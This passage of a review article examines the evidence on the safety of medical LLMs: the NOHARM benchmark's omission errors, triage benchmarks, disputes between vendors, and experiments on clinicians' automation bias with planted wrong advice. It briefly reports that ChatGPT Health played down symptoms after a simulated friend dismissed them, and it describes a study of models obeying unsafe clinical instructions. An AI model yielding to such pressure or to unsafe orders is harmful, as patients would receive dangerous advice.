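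Comparisons within the 2026 version are safer to rely on. Every LLM tested in that version had less potential for severe harm than recommending nothing, which was not true of the 2025 models under the earlier scoring. But errors of omission still made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The 76.6% share of omissions among harmful errors that Lazarus (2026) reports in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* comes from the 2025 version.

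The revision also covers more recent models. The researchers gave the doctors in their trial GPT-5.4 because it was then the strongest model when prompted for complete advice. Lazarus names GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 among the models tested that month.

These numbers are a limited guide for any particular hospital because the cases are mostly puzzling outpatient problems of low urgency. The 2.9% rate, for example, comes from questions that a doctor found hard enough to send to a specialist. Wu and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to hospital inpatients or straightforward primary care visits.

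### Why missing advice is hard to see

A doctor who reads a wrong drug dose can compare it with what she remembers or look it up. If the reply leaves out a necessary test, there is nothing on the screen to check, so she has to think of the test herself, and she may have consulted the model because she was unsure what to do. Wu and colleagues write that a trusted but incomplete answer "looks identical to one that is comprehensive."

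The share of errors that are omissions therefore affects how many errors clinicians are likely to catch. In a hypothetical example, clinicians notice 80% of severe errors of commission but only 30% of severe omissions. If the two kinds are equally common, clinicians catch 55% of them. If four in five severe errors are omissions, they catch 40%. A third more errors get past clinicians in the second case, even though the model's error rate is the same.

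The omission figures may overstate the problem. The automatic grader often counts an action as missing when the answer implies it without stating it. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a competent doctor may provide without being told. Wu and colleagues accept that it may be fairer to blame a clinician who blindly follows the plan as if it were complete than to call these omissions errors of the model. Their figures are best read as the harm that would follow if doctors added nothing of their own.

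Even so, the result gives clinicians a simple and fairly accurate rule, which is that a good model's answer is more likely to leave out needed advice than to include wrong advice. Nearly all the models had lower recall than precision. Asking for complete recommendations improved the general LLMs, so a doctor using one could routinely make that request. The same kind of prompt made the clinical tools worse, probably because their makers had already written careful instructions.

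### Strong on one task, weak on the next

Much of the case that LLMs outperform doctors comes from tests of diagnosis. In 2024, Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview on a range of physicians' reasoning tasks and called its performance "superhuman" in the title of their preprint. The title of the version published in *Science* in 2026 does not include the word. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, cautions that most such comparisons use simulated vignettes and structured case narratives, and do not establish that the models are safe or effective with real patients.

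A vignette can make diagnosis easier because its writer has already chosen which facts to include. In an April 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Succi and colleagues at Mass General Brigham tried to present facts in the order doctors learn them. They tested 21 general-purpose LLMs, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, on 29 published cases. The models first received the patient's age, sex and symptoms, then the examination findings and then the laboratory results.

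Technology Networks' *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that every model tested reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the facts. But every model also failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. A differential diagnosis is the list of illnesses that could explain the early findings and that a doctor should test for. If both figures refer to the same cases, each model failed the differential but still got the final diagnosis right in more than 70% of them.

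In a clinic, a poor differential might have prevented the correct diagnosis, because the list determines which tests the doctor orders. If nobody considers arteritis, the doctor won't order the biopsy that would reveal it. In the study, the models received the next set of facts even when they had failed the previous step, so their accuracy on the final diagnosis is a poor guide to how they would do with a patient when some of the facts are still missing.

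The study has weaknesses. Medical students graded the answers, and the 80% failure rate depends on how complete a list they required. The cases were also published, so some models may have been trained on them. That would help explain the excellent final diagnoses, but it would make the poor differentials more surprising.

Script concordance tests measure how well a model revises its estimates when it gets new information. The examiner describes an uncertain case, adds one new fact and asks how much that fact should change the probability of a diagnosis. Sometimes it should make no difference. McCoy and colleagues built a benchmark of such questions in 2025. The best models did about as well as medical students but worse than experienced doctors. Wu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models have improved on tests of medical knowledge without consistently improving at managing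 complex cases.

A model that diagnoses well can still be poor at triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. In July, Cortico (2026), a Canadian clinical software company, published first results from MedSafe-Dx, a benchmark of simulated patients. Gemini 3 Pro Preview included the right diagnosis among its top three more often than any other model, in 87.2% of cases, but had the lowest safety score, 62.4%. It could name an illness and still not treat the case as urgent. GPT-5.2 had the best safety score, 97.6%, and missed only 5 of 156 urgent cases, but it escalated 71% of the routine ones. Doctors who receive that many unnecessary warnings may start to ignore the correct ones too.

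The company's commercial interest is one reason to treat these figures with caution. Another is that Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* has replaced its scoring method, because a review judged that about two-thirds of the answers penalised under the old one were safe. The contrast between diagnosis and urgency may hold under the new method, but the original percentages are not a sound basis for choosing a model.

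### The same case, asked again or asked differently

A doctor expects two descriptions of the same patient to receive the same advice. NOHARM tests this with ten altered versions of each case. Specialists chose changes, such as an extra item in the medical history, that should not affect what the doctor does. Wu and colleagues found that every model did worse on the altered versions, though the clinical tools' performance dropped less than that of the general LLMs.

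This result comes closest, of all those on models alone, to measuring erratic failure. A doctor cannot foresee an error that depends on a detail she rightly considers irrelevant, and the model's success with a similar patient last week is less reassuring than she would think. The result also means that tests with one wording per case will tend to overestimate how well a model does on the messier descriptions that doctors type.

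Other people's opinions can also change a model's answer. Early in 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health tool for the public, on nearly 1,000 scenarios made by varying 60 vignettes. Tangermann reports in *ChatGPT Health Is Staggeringly Bad at Recognizing Life-Threatening Medical Emergencies* that the tool was almost 12 times more likely to play down symptoms after a simulated friend or patient said the situation was not serious.

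Doctors can cause the same problem. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* reports that a clinician's suggestions can improve a model's advice or make it worse. The researchers gave models a clinician's proposed next steps, including 246 that physicians had rated as harmful to some degree, to see which the models would repeat.

Amoei and colleagues propose an audit of shared errors in which the model is not given the clinician's diagnosis. In practice, a doctor may type "probably a tension headache" before she asks her question. If this sways the model's answer towards her view, the two will share more errors in the clinic than the audit found, and she will mistake the model's agreement for an independent second opinion.

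Models can also give different answers to the same wording, because LLMs usually choose their words partly at random. A study led by Mount Sinai, published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026, gave 20 open-weight models 601 cases that contained an unsafe instruction and offered a choice of safe and harmful actions. The researchers ran the same input ten times. According to Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, the category of response stayed the same in 80.4% of these groups of ten. In some of the others, the model switched between safe and harmful choices.

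A single trial can easily miss such a switch. A model that makes the harmful choice in two runs out of ten will pass a one-run test 80% of the time. Asking the question again is also a weak check for a doctor. If the answers differ, she knows that at least one is wrong or incomplete, but she learns much less if they agree, since a model can be consistently wrong.

In the same study, short safety reminders reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%. The cases were multiple-choice questions that tested whether models would obey bad orders, and the researchers say the results do not estimate risk in a working hospital.

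### Whether other scores predict safety

A model's general ability only partly predicts its clinical safety. In the 2025 version of NOHARM, safety correlated only moderately with scores on existing tests of AI ability and medical knowledge, at best 0.61 to 0.64. In a straight-line fit, correlations of that size account for about 37% to 41% of the variation in safety between models, leaving more than half unexplained.

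Wu and colleagues also found that a model's size and release date made only a minor difference, as did whether it was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. An executive could use general scores to exclude very weak models but not to choose among good ones. The correlations are based on 31 models from 2025 and may have changed since.

If models fail on different cases, one could check another. The 2026 version of NOHARM offers indirect evidence on this by comparing models that reviewed each other's answers with models that reviewed their own. Review by a different model was better by 2.6 percentage points on average, which suggests, as the researchers say, that the models' errors overlap only partly. But the gain was small, and which model gave the final answer mattered more. Some combinations did worse than a single strong model.

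A hospital that adds a second LLM as a reviewer should expect some benefit, but it should not expect the two models' errors to be independent, since those of separately written programs are not. Counting which models fail together on each case would be more useful than comparing average scores, because it would show whether the remaining hard cases are hard for all the models.

### Disputes over benchmarks

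Companies have criticised the tests that rank their products, sometimes with good reason. One disputed test is a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* from NYU Langone Health in New York, whose ranking was the opposite of the revised NOHARM's. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better than two specialised products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI.

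OpenEvidence replied that the general models had already seen common benchmark questions and their answers. Such contamination makes a score partly a test of memory. The company also objected that HealthBench, a benchmark built by OpenAI, rewards style. In one example, its tool scored 20% lower because it had not used a particular email header. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski reports that the published peer reviews raised a related worry about "epistemic circularity", in which the same institutions and methods shape the benchmarks, the scoring and the models. The researchers responded by adding a third test.

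That test consisted of 100 questions from physicians, and the general models did better on it too, so contamination of the older benchmarks cannot be the whole explanation. The two studies used different models and tasks, and the products they tested only partly overlapped. NOHARM, for example, requires a complete management plan. It is quite possible that both rankings are right for what each study measured. Kucharski also notes that OpenEvidence had itself advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing examination in 2025.

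The test of ChatGPT Health led to a similar argument. The main result was that the tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. The tool also sent 64% of people who did not need immediate care to the emergency department, Tangermann reports. A member of OpenAI's health team replied that the underestimates came from only two clinical scenarios, about 85% of them from one, and that the test had forced the tool to choose an answer without asking questions. When OpenAI let the tool respond freely, it asked for more information in over 80% of the apparently concerning cases. A group at Macquarie University also argued that the result depended heavily on the test's format.

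If OpenAI is right about the scenarios, 52% is a poor estimate of the tool's error rate on emergencies in general. It would still be evidence about the pattern of errors, because people can learn to expect a fault if the tool repeatedly misjudges the same dangerous situation. OpenAI's own test is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a tool that asks a question may still give wrong advice afterwards, and a sick person may not answer the question well.

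Wu and colleagues point to studies in which models scored well on image-based questions without seeing the images, and in which models confidently described images that nobody had provided. A high score on an image-based benchmark may therefore reflect clues in the text, so it is weak evidence that the model can read a scan.

NOHARM has some protection against contamination. The researchers published some cases, kept the rest private, and trained two models on the public ones. Both models became nearly perfect on the public cases but not on the private ones, which is the pattern memorization would produce. No tested model showed this pattern, which suggests that none had memorized the public cases. The check would not detect a company that had kept copies of the private cases. The researchers tried to prevent this by asking makers of clinical tools for access that stored no data.

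Daniel Nadler, the head of OpenEvidence, nevertheless complained to Lazarus that a rigorous study would not let AI companies ask for "re-tests," and disputed the score of his competitor Doximity. He also pointed out that NOHARM has not been peer reviewed, a fair criticism that applies equally to the results that favour his company.

The benchmark is now set up for repeated testing. ARISE, the network of Stanford and Harvard researchers behind NOHARM, runs a public ranking called MAST. According to ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, a developer gives ARISE's software access to a model, the software sends it the cases, and people review the results before publication. A full run costs roughly $125 to $400 for a large model, cheap enough to repeat after every update. As of May 2026, NOHARM was the only benchmark in use on MAST, and a script concordance test had been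 announced.

Companies now use the rankings as advertising. In *Independent benchmark* (2026), AMBOSS claims first place for its LiSA tool, with an F1 score of 86.15% and the lowest rate of potential severe harm, 2.9%. Doximity also claims first place overall, for its Ask tool. The study found no significant differences in severe-harm rates among the four clinical tools, so this evidence gives a hospital little reason to prefer one to another.

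OpenEvidence (2026) recommends judging medical AI by which tools doctors choose instead. It argues that a physician knows "within a handful of queries" whether an AI is good enough. The error rates in NOHARM suggest that a handful is too few. If a tool makes a severe error in 2.9% of cases, a doctor who asks it five questions has an 86% chance of encountering none. If it makes one in 10% of cases, she still has a 59% chance of encountering none. She would also have to recognise any errors that did occur, most of which would be omissions.

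## Experiments on whether clinicians notice wrong AI advice

A doctor can judge an LLM from her own questions only if she notices when an answer is wrong. To find out how often clinicians notice, researchers give them wrong advice on selected cases and compare their decisions with those they make with correct advice or none. These experiments test whether clinicians spot individual errors, but not whether they know a tool's error rate or error pattern.

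Researchers choose the errors themselves because natural ones are too rare for a small experiment. If 44 physicians each worked through six vignettes with an LLM that is wrong 3% of the time, they would see about eight wrong answers in total, and more than four in five physicians would see none. If the researchers plant errors in three of the six vignettes for half of the physicians, they can observe 66 cases in which a physician receives wrong advice.

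The measured effect of wrong advice depends on what it is compared with. For example, if doctors are right on 70% of cases on their own, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice, an experiment that compares wrong advice with correct advice finds a gap of 35 points. Of those, 15 points are harm from the wrong advice and 20 are the help that correct advice would have given. A hospital that wants to know whether wrong advice leaves its doctors worse off than no advice needs the unaided figure, which most of the experiments below do not report.

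### Physicians with AI training

In the summer of 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on 44 physicians. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically, so they should have been hard to mislead. *NEJM AI* published the trial in 2026, and the figures here come from the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

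Forty-four physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. For each one, they could read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, consult conventional sources, or do neither. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to get the model's recommendations unchanged and the other 22 to get recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the vignettes. Three physicians scored each answer, without knowing which group it came from, on its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps it proposed.

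| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three vignettes on which both groups got good advice. If the planted errors did not lower accuracy on those, the drop in correct leading diagnoses on the other three was about 37 points. About 70% of the participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. If the errors affected only those participants, their drop on the same three vignettes was about 52 points. Both estimates are rough, but they show how much an average over all vignettes and physicians can understate the effect of reading a wrong answer.

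Physicians in the two groups consulted the tool at similar rates, so those who saw flawed recommendations apparently did not stop using it, at least not within six cases.

The training may still have helped. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how untrained physicians would have done. The trial also had no group without AI advice, so an unknown part of the drop is due to physicians missing out on helpful advice. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce the effect of wrong advice.

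### Whether the machine is to blame

In a reply to the trial by Qazi and colleagues, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A doctor may well follow a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter too. If doctors are as likely to follow a colleague's wrong diagnosis as an AI's, "automation bias" is a misleading name for what the trial measured.

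To find out whether physicians trust wrong advice more when it comes from ChatGPT, researchers would need another group who read the same wrong text but believe a colleague wrote it. That group would do better than the ChatGPT group if physicians trust the AI more, and just as badly if the problem is bad advice in general. A further group with no advice would show how much of the drop in performance came from the wrong advice making physicians do worse than they would have unaided.

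In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues had already run the first of these comparisons, using chest X-rays. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read X-rays but have less training in it. Each participant saw eight cases, six with accurate diagnostic advice and two with inaccurate advice. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

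The radiologists scored 40 points higher with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians scored 38 points higher. The label on the advice made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, yet they followed it about as often, so doctors' stated opinions of AI are a poor guide to whether they will follow its advice.

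This supports the objection but does not prove that the label never matters. Each participant saw only two cases with wrong advice, giving about 265 relevant decisions under each label, and a test of that size could miss a difference of several percentage points. Participants also read a short piece of advice beside an X-ray, which is quite different from reading a page of confident LLM prose. Nobody appears to have repeated the Qazi trial with the same text labelled as human advice.

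Whether doctors follow wrong advice more readily when it comes from AI matters less for deployment risk than the debate suggests, because the patient comes to the same harm either way. But it does affect the remedy. If doctors are swayed just as much by a colleague's wrong advice, warning them about AI in particular will do little. The practical difference between an LLM and a colleague is then that the LLM can offer an opinion on every patient.

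Gaube and colleagues also looked for individual differences. They called physicians susceptible if they answered incorrectly on both cases that came with wrong advice, which 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians did, while 28% and 17%, respectively, got both right. Two cases per person are too few to identify distinct types of doctor. Based on these figures, radiologists were right on about 50% of the wrongly advised cases. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance on each case, about 25% would get both wrong by chance. The same calculation gives 39% for the other physicians. The observed figures are only about three points higher, so a hospital could not use a short test like this to pick out the doctors who need watching. Consistent with this, none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured significantly predicted susceptibility.

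### Wrong suggestions after a run of right ones

The best-known experiment on the subject, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), predates widespread use of LLMs. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they described as an AI system. The system suggested a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. It was right on the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and then wrong on 12 of the next 40.

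| Radiologists' experience | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still misread most of those mammograms. The three groups performed almost equally when the suggestions were correct. A department that reviewed only cases its AI got right would therefore not see that some of its staff were much more likely than others to be misled by wrong suggestions.

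Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow the system when it graded a mammogram as more suspicious than it was. That kind of error leads to needless recalls and biopsies rather than missed cancers, so the errors in this experiment varied a good deal in severity.

Sánchez accepts the experiment as good evidence that wrong AI advice can mislead radiologists, but not as an estimate of how much it reduces accuracy in clinics. The AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than a system in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. All 27 readers also began with a run of correct suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much that run contributed to the effect.

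An AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a cancer. Sánchez describes a 2026 experiment by Taib and colleagues, who tracked the eye movements of ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service as they read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. Both figures come from the same readers, so the AI made their performance on these cases worse rather than merely failing to improve it. Taken at face value, the drop means that readers with the AI overlooked nearly half of the cancers they would have found alone in these cases. However, the experiment was small, and Taib and colleagues had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors.

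### Whether expertise protects

In August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study led by researchers at MIT and Columbia, with results that seemed more reassuring. Zewe reports in an article for MIT, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians "caught AI errors" that misled lay people. The details are in the preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

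In the first of the study's two parts, 623 lay people looked at 12 photographs of skin and judged whether each showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, which is a dangerous cancer. The AI was right on 10 of the 12. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by an LLM. The AI raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%.

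The LLM's explanations made lay people follow the AI more closely, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was right, its help raised their accuracy by 13.4 points with an LLM explanation and by 8.6 points with the prediction alone. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 points with an explanation and by 14.6 points without one. Because the AI was usually right, the explanations still gave the largest overall gain. If people's behaviour stayed the same, AI help with explanations would leave them less accurate than no help only if the AI was right less than about 61% of the time. A more persuasive display can therefore produce better average accuracy even though it does more harm when the AI is wrong, which is a bad tradeoff if the wrong answers include missed melanomas.

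The second part gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They saw photographs of 34 possible skin conditions, without the patient's age or history, and typed in up to three diagnoses per case. Unaided, they listed the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases and among their three in 16.1%. The AI was right about 79% of the time, and with its help those figures rose by about 21 and 43 percentage points. Its wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy.

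Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, but a score of 11.5% could not fall much. The physicians saw about 380 wrong predictions in total, two or three each. If they were as accurate on those cases as on the rest, the AI could have turned only about 44 correct leading diagnoses into wrong ones. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis kept the same score, so the measure missed most of the cases in which the AI might have misled her.

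The physicians also made limited use of good advice. If the whole gain came from cases the AI got right, they moved its diagnosis into first place in about 31% of the cases where they would otherwise have put something else there, and included it among their three in about 65%. This looks more like hedging than catching errors. Hedging is easy with a list of three, because a doctor can add the AI's diagnosis without giving up her own, but in a clinic she often has to choose one treatment.

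The same data contain some better evidence of discernment. The physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy more closely with LLM explanations than without AI (a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08), and this benefit held on cases the AI got wrong.

To compare expertise more fairly, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The researchers classed participants as "deferential" if they were right only on cases the AI got right. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students after adjustment, with a confidence interval that nearly reached zero. This definition also doesn't distinguish weak diagnosticians from trusting ones, because someone who would have failed the two or three cases the AI got wrong even without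 seeing its advice still counts as deferential. It is therefore unsurprising that deferential participants were less accurate on their own.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, emphasizes another result, that physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. The largest increase was 19 points, among physicians with LLM explanations. The 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so that increase amounts to three or four people. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders. Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis first may still be sensible, but this experiment only weakly supports it.

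A breast-imaging simulation from Turkey showed a much larger difference between beginners and more advanced trainees. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented cases as written reports without images, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a short interpretation. Each case had two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with a wrong estimate. Every resident saw one version of each case, so about half the estimates were wrong.

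The ten residents in their first three years chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimates were sound and 45.3% when they were wrong. For cancers, their rate of correct choices fell from 92% to 48%. The ten residents in their fourth or fifth year had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, and their overall rate barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

The residents often doubted the AI when it was wrong. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence in it was 4 for sound estimates and 2 for wrong ones. Gaube and colleagues likewise found that physicians felt less sure of diagnoses based on inaccurate advice. Yet in about a fifth of the cases where the AI was wrong and a resident had graded the findings correctly, the resident still chose the management that the AI's estimate implied. Doubt did not reliably lead people to reject the advice, so training staff to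 be more suspicious might change their decisions less than a hospital hopes.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* also found that experience mattered when AI raised false alarms on brain scans. Nine readers assessed scans for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, with and without the AI's marks. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 63% of readings without the AI but only 23% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on just 30 readings.

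Skill at the particular task generally seems to protect clinicians from wrong AI advice, though not completely. A clinician who can work out the answer herself can check the advice against it. General seniority is a less promising safeguard. Primary care doctors tend to ask an LLM about the cases they are unsure of, and on those questions even the most experienced doctor may be closer in skill to a first-year resident than to an expert.

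### Why the results differ

The size of the drop ranges from nothing to about 60 points, partly because the experiments measured different things.

| Experiment | Form of the advice | Share of advice that was wrong | Drop in accuracy with wrong advice | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | Written LLM recommendations | 50% in the misled group | 18 points, averaged over right and wrong advice | Error-free advice |
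| Gaube and colleagues | Short diagnostic advice | 25% | 38 to 40 points | Correct advice |
| Dratsch and colleagues | BI-RADS grade | 30% after the opening run | 37 to 60 points | Correct advice |
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | Prediction, with or without an explanation | 17% | 15 to 21 points | No advice |
| Xu and colleagues, physicians | Prediction, with or without an explanation | About 21% | Close to zero | No advice |
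| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Risk estimate and interpretation | About 50% | 32 points for early residents, 1 for advanced | Correct advice |

The results vary partly because the experiments used different comparisons. Those with the largest drops compared wrong advice with correct advice, so their figures include the benefit clinicians missed by not getting correct advice. Xu and colleagues compared wrong advice with no advice, which gives a smaller drop for the same behaviour.

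Whether clinicians can check the AI's advice depends on the task. The advanced residents had a full written report from which they could work out the risk themselves. The physicians in the skin study had only a photograph, and often could not have named the condition with or without the AI. When clinicians are highly accurate at a task on their own, wrong advice can reduce their accuracy more, but it is also easier for them to recognise.

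How plausible the error was may matter even more. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues set their wrong estimates between 33 and 80 percentage points away from the sound ones. An advanced resident who sees a low risk figure next to a description of a typical cancer has good reason to distrust the figure. In the X-ray experiment, some of the largest drops came on cases where the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss things. Wrong advice in those cases matched what a hurried reader would have concluded anyway, as it does when the AI and the clinician make the same error.

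The way AI advice is displayed can make an error seem more plausible, at least to a novice. In one case from the skin study, the AI classed a harmless but odd-looking mole as a melanoma, and the LLM's explanation matched the mole's features to textbook signs of melanoma, such as an asymmetrical shape. Xu and colleagues found that such explanations tended to misread a real but ambiguous feature as support for the wrong diagnosis, and rarely invented one. A misread feature is harder to refute by looking at the picture than an invented one.

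The share of wrong advice probably affects trust too. Residents who saw a bad estimate in every second case had reason to become wary early on, while the mammography readers had just seen ten good suggestions in a row. But these experiments differ in several ways, and none of them varied only the error rate, so how much each factor matters is partly a guess.

### Planted errors and natural ones

A planted-error experiment cannot show how often patients would be harmed, because the researchers decided how often the advice was wrong. The 18-point drop in the Qazi trial applies to a tool that is wrong in half of its cases. If a tool is wrong in 3% of cases, and its errors lower accuracy in those cases by 37 points, as in the rough estimate above, it leads to about one extra wrong diagnosis in 100 cases.

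Even that assumes doctors would treat a rare error as they treated a common one, but people tend to check a reliable system less. Participants in an experiment may also be expecting tricks, so doctors could catch a smaller share of errors in a clinic than in experiments. Such a tool still cannot directly cause more than 3 wrong diagnoses in 100 cases, but the experiments give no comparable limit on how severe the errors could be.

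Planted errors may also fall on different cases from the ones a real model would get wrong. Researchers usually choose which vignettes get wrong advice to suit the study design, as when Dusunceli Atman and colleagues prepared a wrong version of every case. If a real model's errors fall mostly on cases that clinicians find hard, the experiment will overestimate how often clinicians catch errors. Xu and colleagues saw some signs of the opposite in their skin images. The AI did poorly on atypical symptoms and unexpected features, and people did well on some of the images it got wrong.

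A planted error can be easier or harder to spot than one the model makes itself, depending on how it is written. A researcher who edits one diagnosis in an LLM's answer may leave reasoning that supports the original, and an attentive reader will notice the contradiction. When the model makes the mistake itself, the rest of its answer is usually consistent with it. But a clinician who writes errors to deceive colleagues knows which mistakes they find believable, and may produce more convincing ones than a model would.

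Using real mistakes avoids part of this problem. Xu and colleagues kept their models' actual predictions and picked images so that a fixed share of the predictions would be wrong. The errors were therefore ones the models had really made, although they didn't occur at their natural rate. A hospital could do the same with wrong answers from its own LLM if someone had established the correct answers. It would still need many cases to estimate separately how often clinicians notice errors for routine and hard patients, or how often they notice mild and severe errors.

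Experiments with vignettes also remove some of the ways clinicians catch errors in practice. A doctor with a real patient can repeat the examination, ask another question or wait for a test result, and a nurse or pharmacist may object to the plan. But doctors in practice have less time than the physicians in Pakistan, who had more than 12 minutes per case, and they have other patients to attend to. It is hard to say whether, overall, clinicians notice more errors in practice or in these experiments.

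For LLMs, the most important gap in these experiments is the type of error they tested. More than 80% of severe errors in the 2026 NOHARM results were omissions, but the wrong advice in these experiments was mostly a diagnosis, grade or risk figure that the reader could see and question. Taib and colleagues tested the effect of a missing prompt, but in images, not text. The doctor treating the man with a headache would have to notice that the reply doesn't mention steroids, and the results above don't show how often she would.

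## Experiments on whether clinicians learn where an AI fails

A doctor who follows a wrong answer from an AI tool may still learn from it if she finds out what happened to the patient and remembers what the tool advised. She can then take more care with the next similar case, and in time she may learn the tool's error pattern. To test this, researchers need to show participants many cases with advice from the same tool and tell them how each one turned out.

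### An AI label that meant nothing

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two experiments of this kind with a total of 223 physicians recruited online. The physicians imagined treating an invented rare disease, "Lyndsay syndrome", with an invented drug still in development. Each physician saw 60 patients, one at a time, and knew only how an AI had classified them. The AI labelled 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each one, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

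The patients' labels were meaningless and did not affect recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

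| | First experiment (drug works) | Second experiment (drug useless) |
|---|---|---|
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Drug's rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. In the first experiment, they rated the AI's classification an average of 3.65 on a scale where 5 meant "very reliable". Their opinion of the AI made no significant difference to how closely they followed it, as in the experiment with chest X-rays.

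The physicians could have gone wrong by comparing overall recovery in the two groups. In the first experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 others. About 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would then have recovered. The second group did worse only because fewer of its patients got the drug, but the difference could seem to confirm the AI's labels. To discover that the AI was wrong, a physician had to compare recovery among only the treated patients in each group.

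In the second experiment, about 21 of 30 patients recovered in each group, so the totals no longer supported the AI. The average physician left about 25 patients untreated and would have seen 18 of them recover, which is good evidence against the drug. But she would also have seen about 16 "high sensitivity" patients recover after she treated them, compared with about 8 of the others. Someone who counts these recoveries and forgets the untreated patients will conclude, as the physicians did, that the drug works and that it works better in the "high sensitivity" group.

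Sixty patients provide less evidence about the labels than it may seem. By chance alone, recovery rates among a physician's treated patients would differ between the two groups by 14 points or more about a third of the time, so a physician who initially believed the AI could reasonably keep some of that belief. But chance is a poor explanation for the drug ratings in the second experiment, because it would rarely make a useless drug look as effective as the average physician thought it was.

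The physicians in these experiments had to notice that the labels were uninformative for every patient, which is easier than working out which patients a real tool gets wrong. It is also unclear how much the AI mattered, because no group of physicians received the same labels from a human source. Vinas, Blanco Bregón and Matute found much the same behaviour in lay people in an earlier 2025 study, *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, which did not explicitly describe the classification as the work of an AI. Any official-looking label might therefore have a similar effect.

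### How far an invented disease carries over

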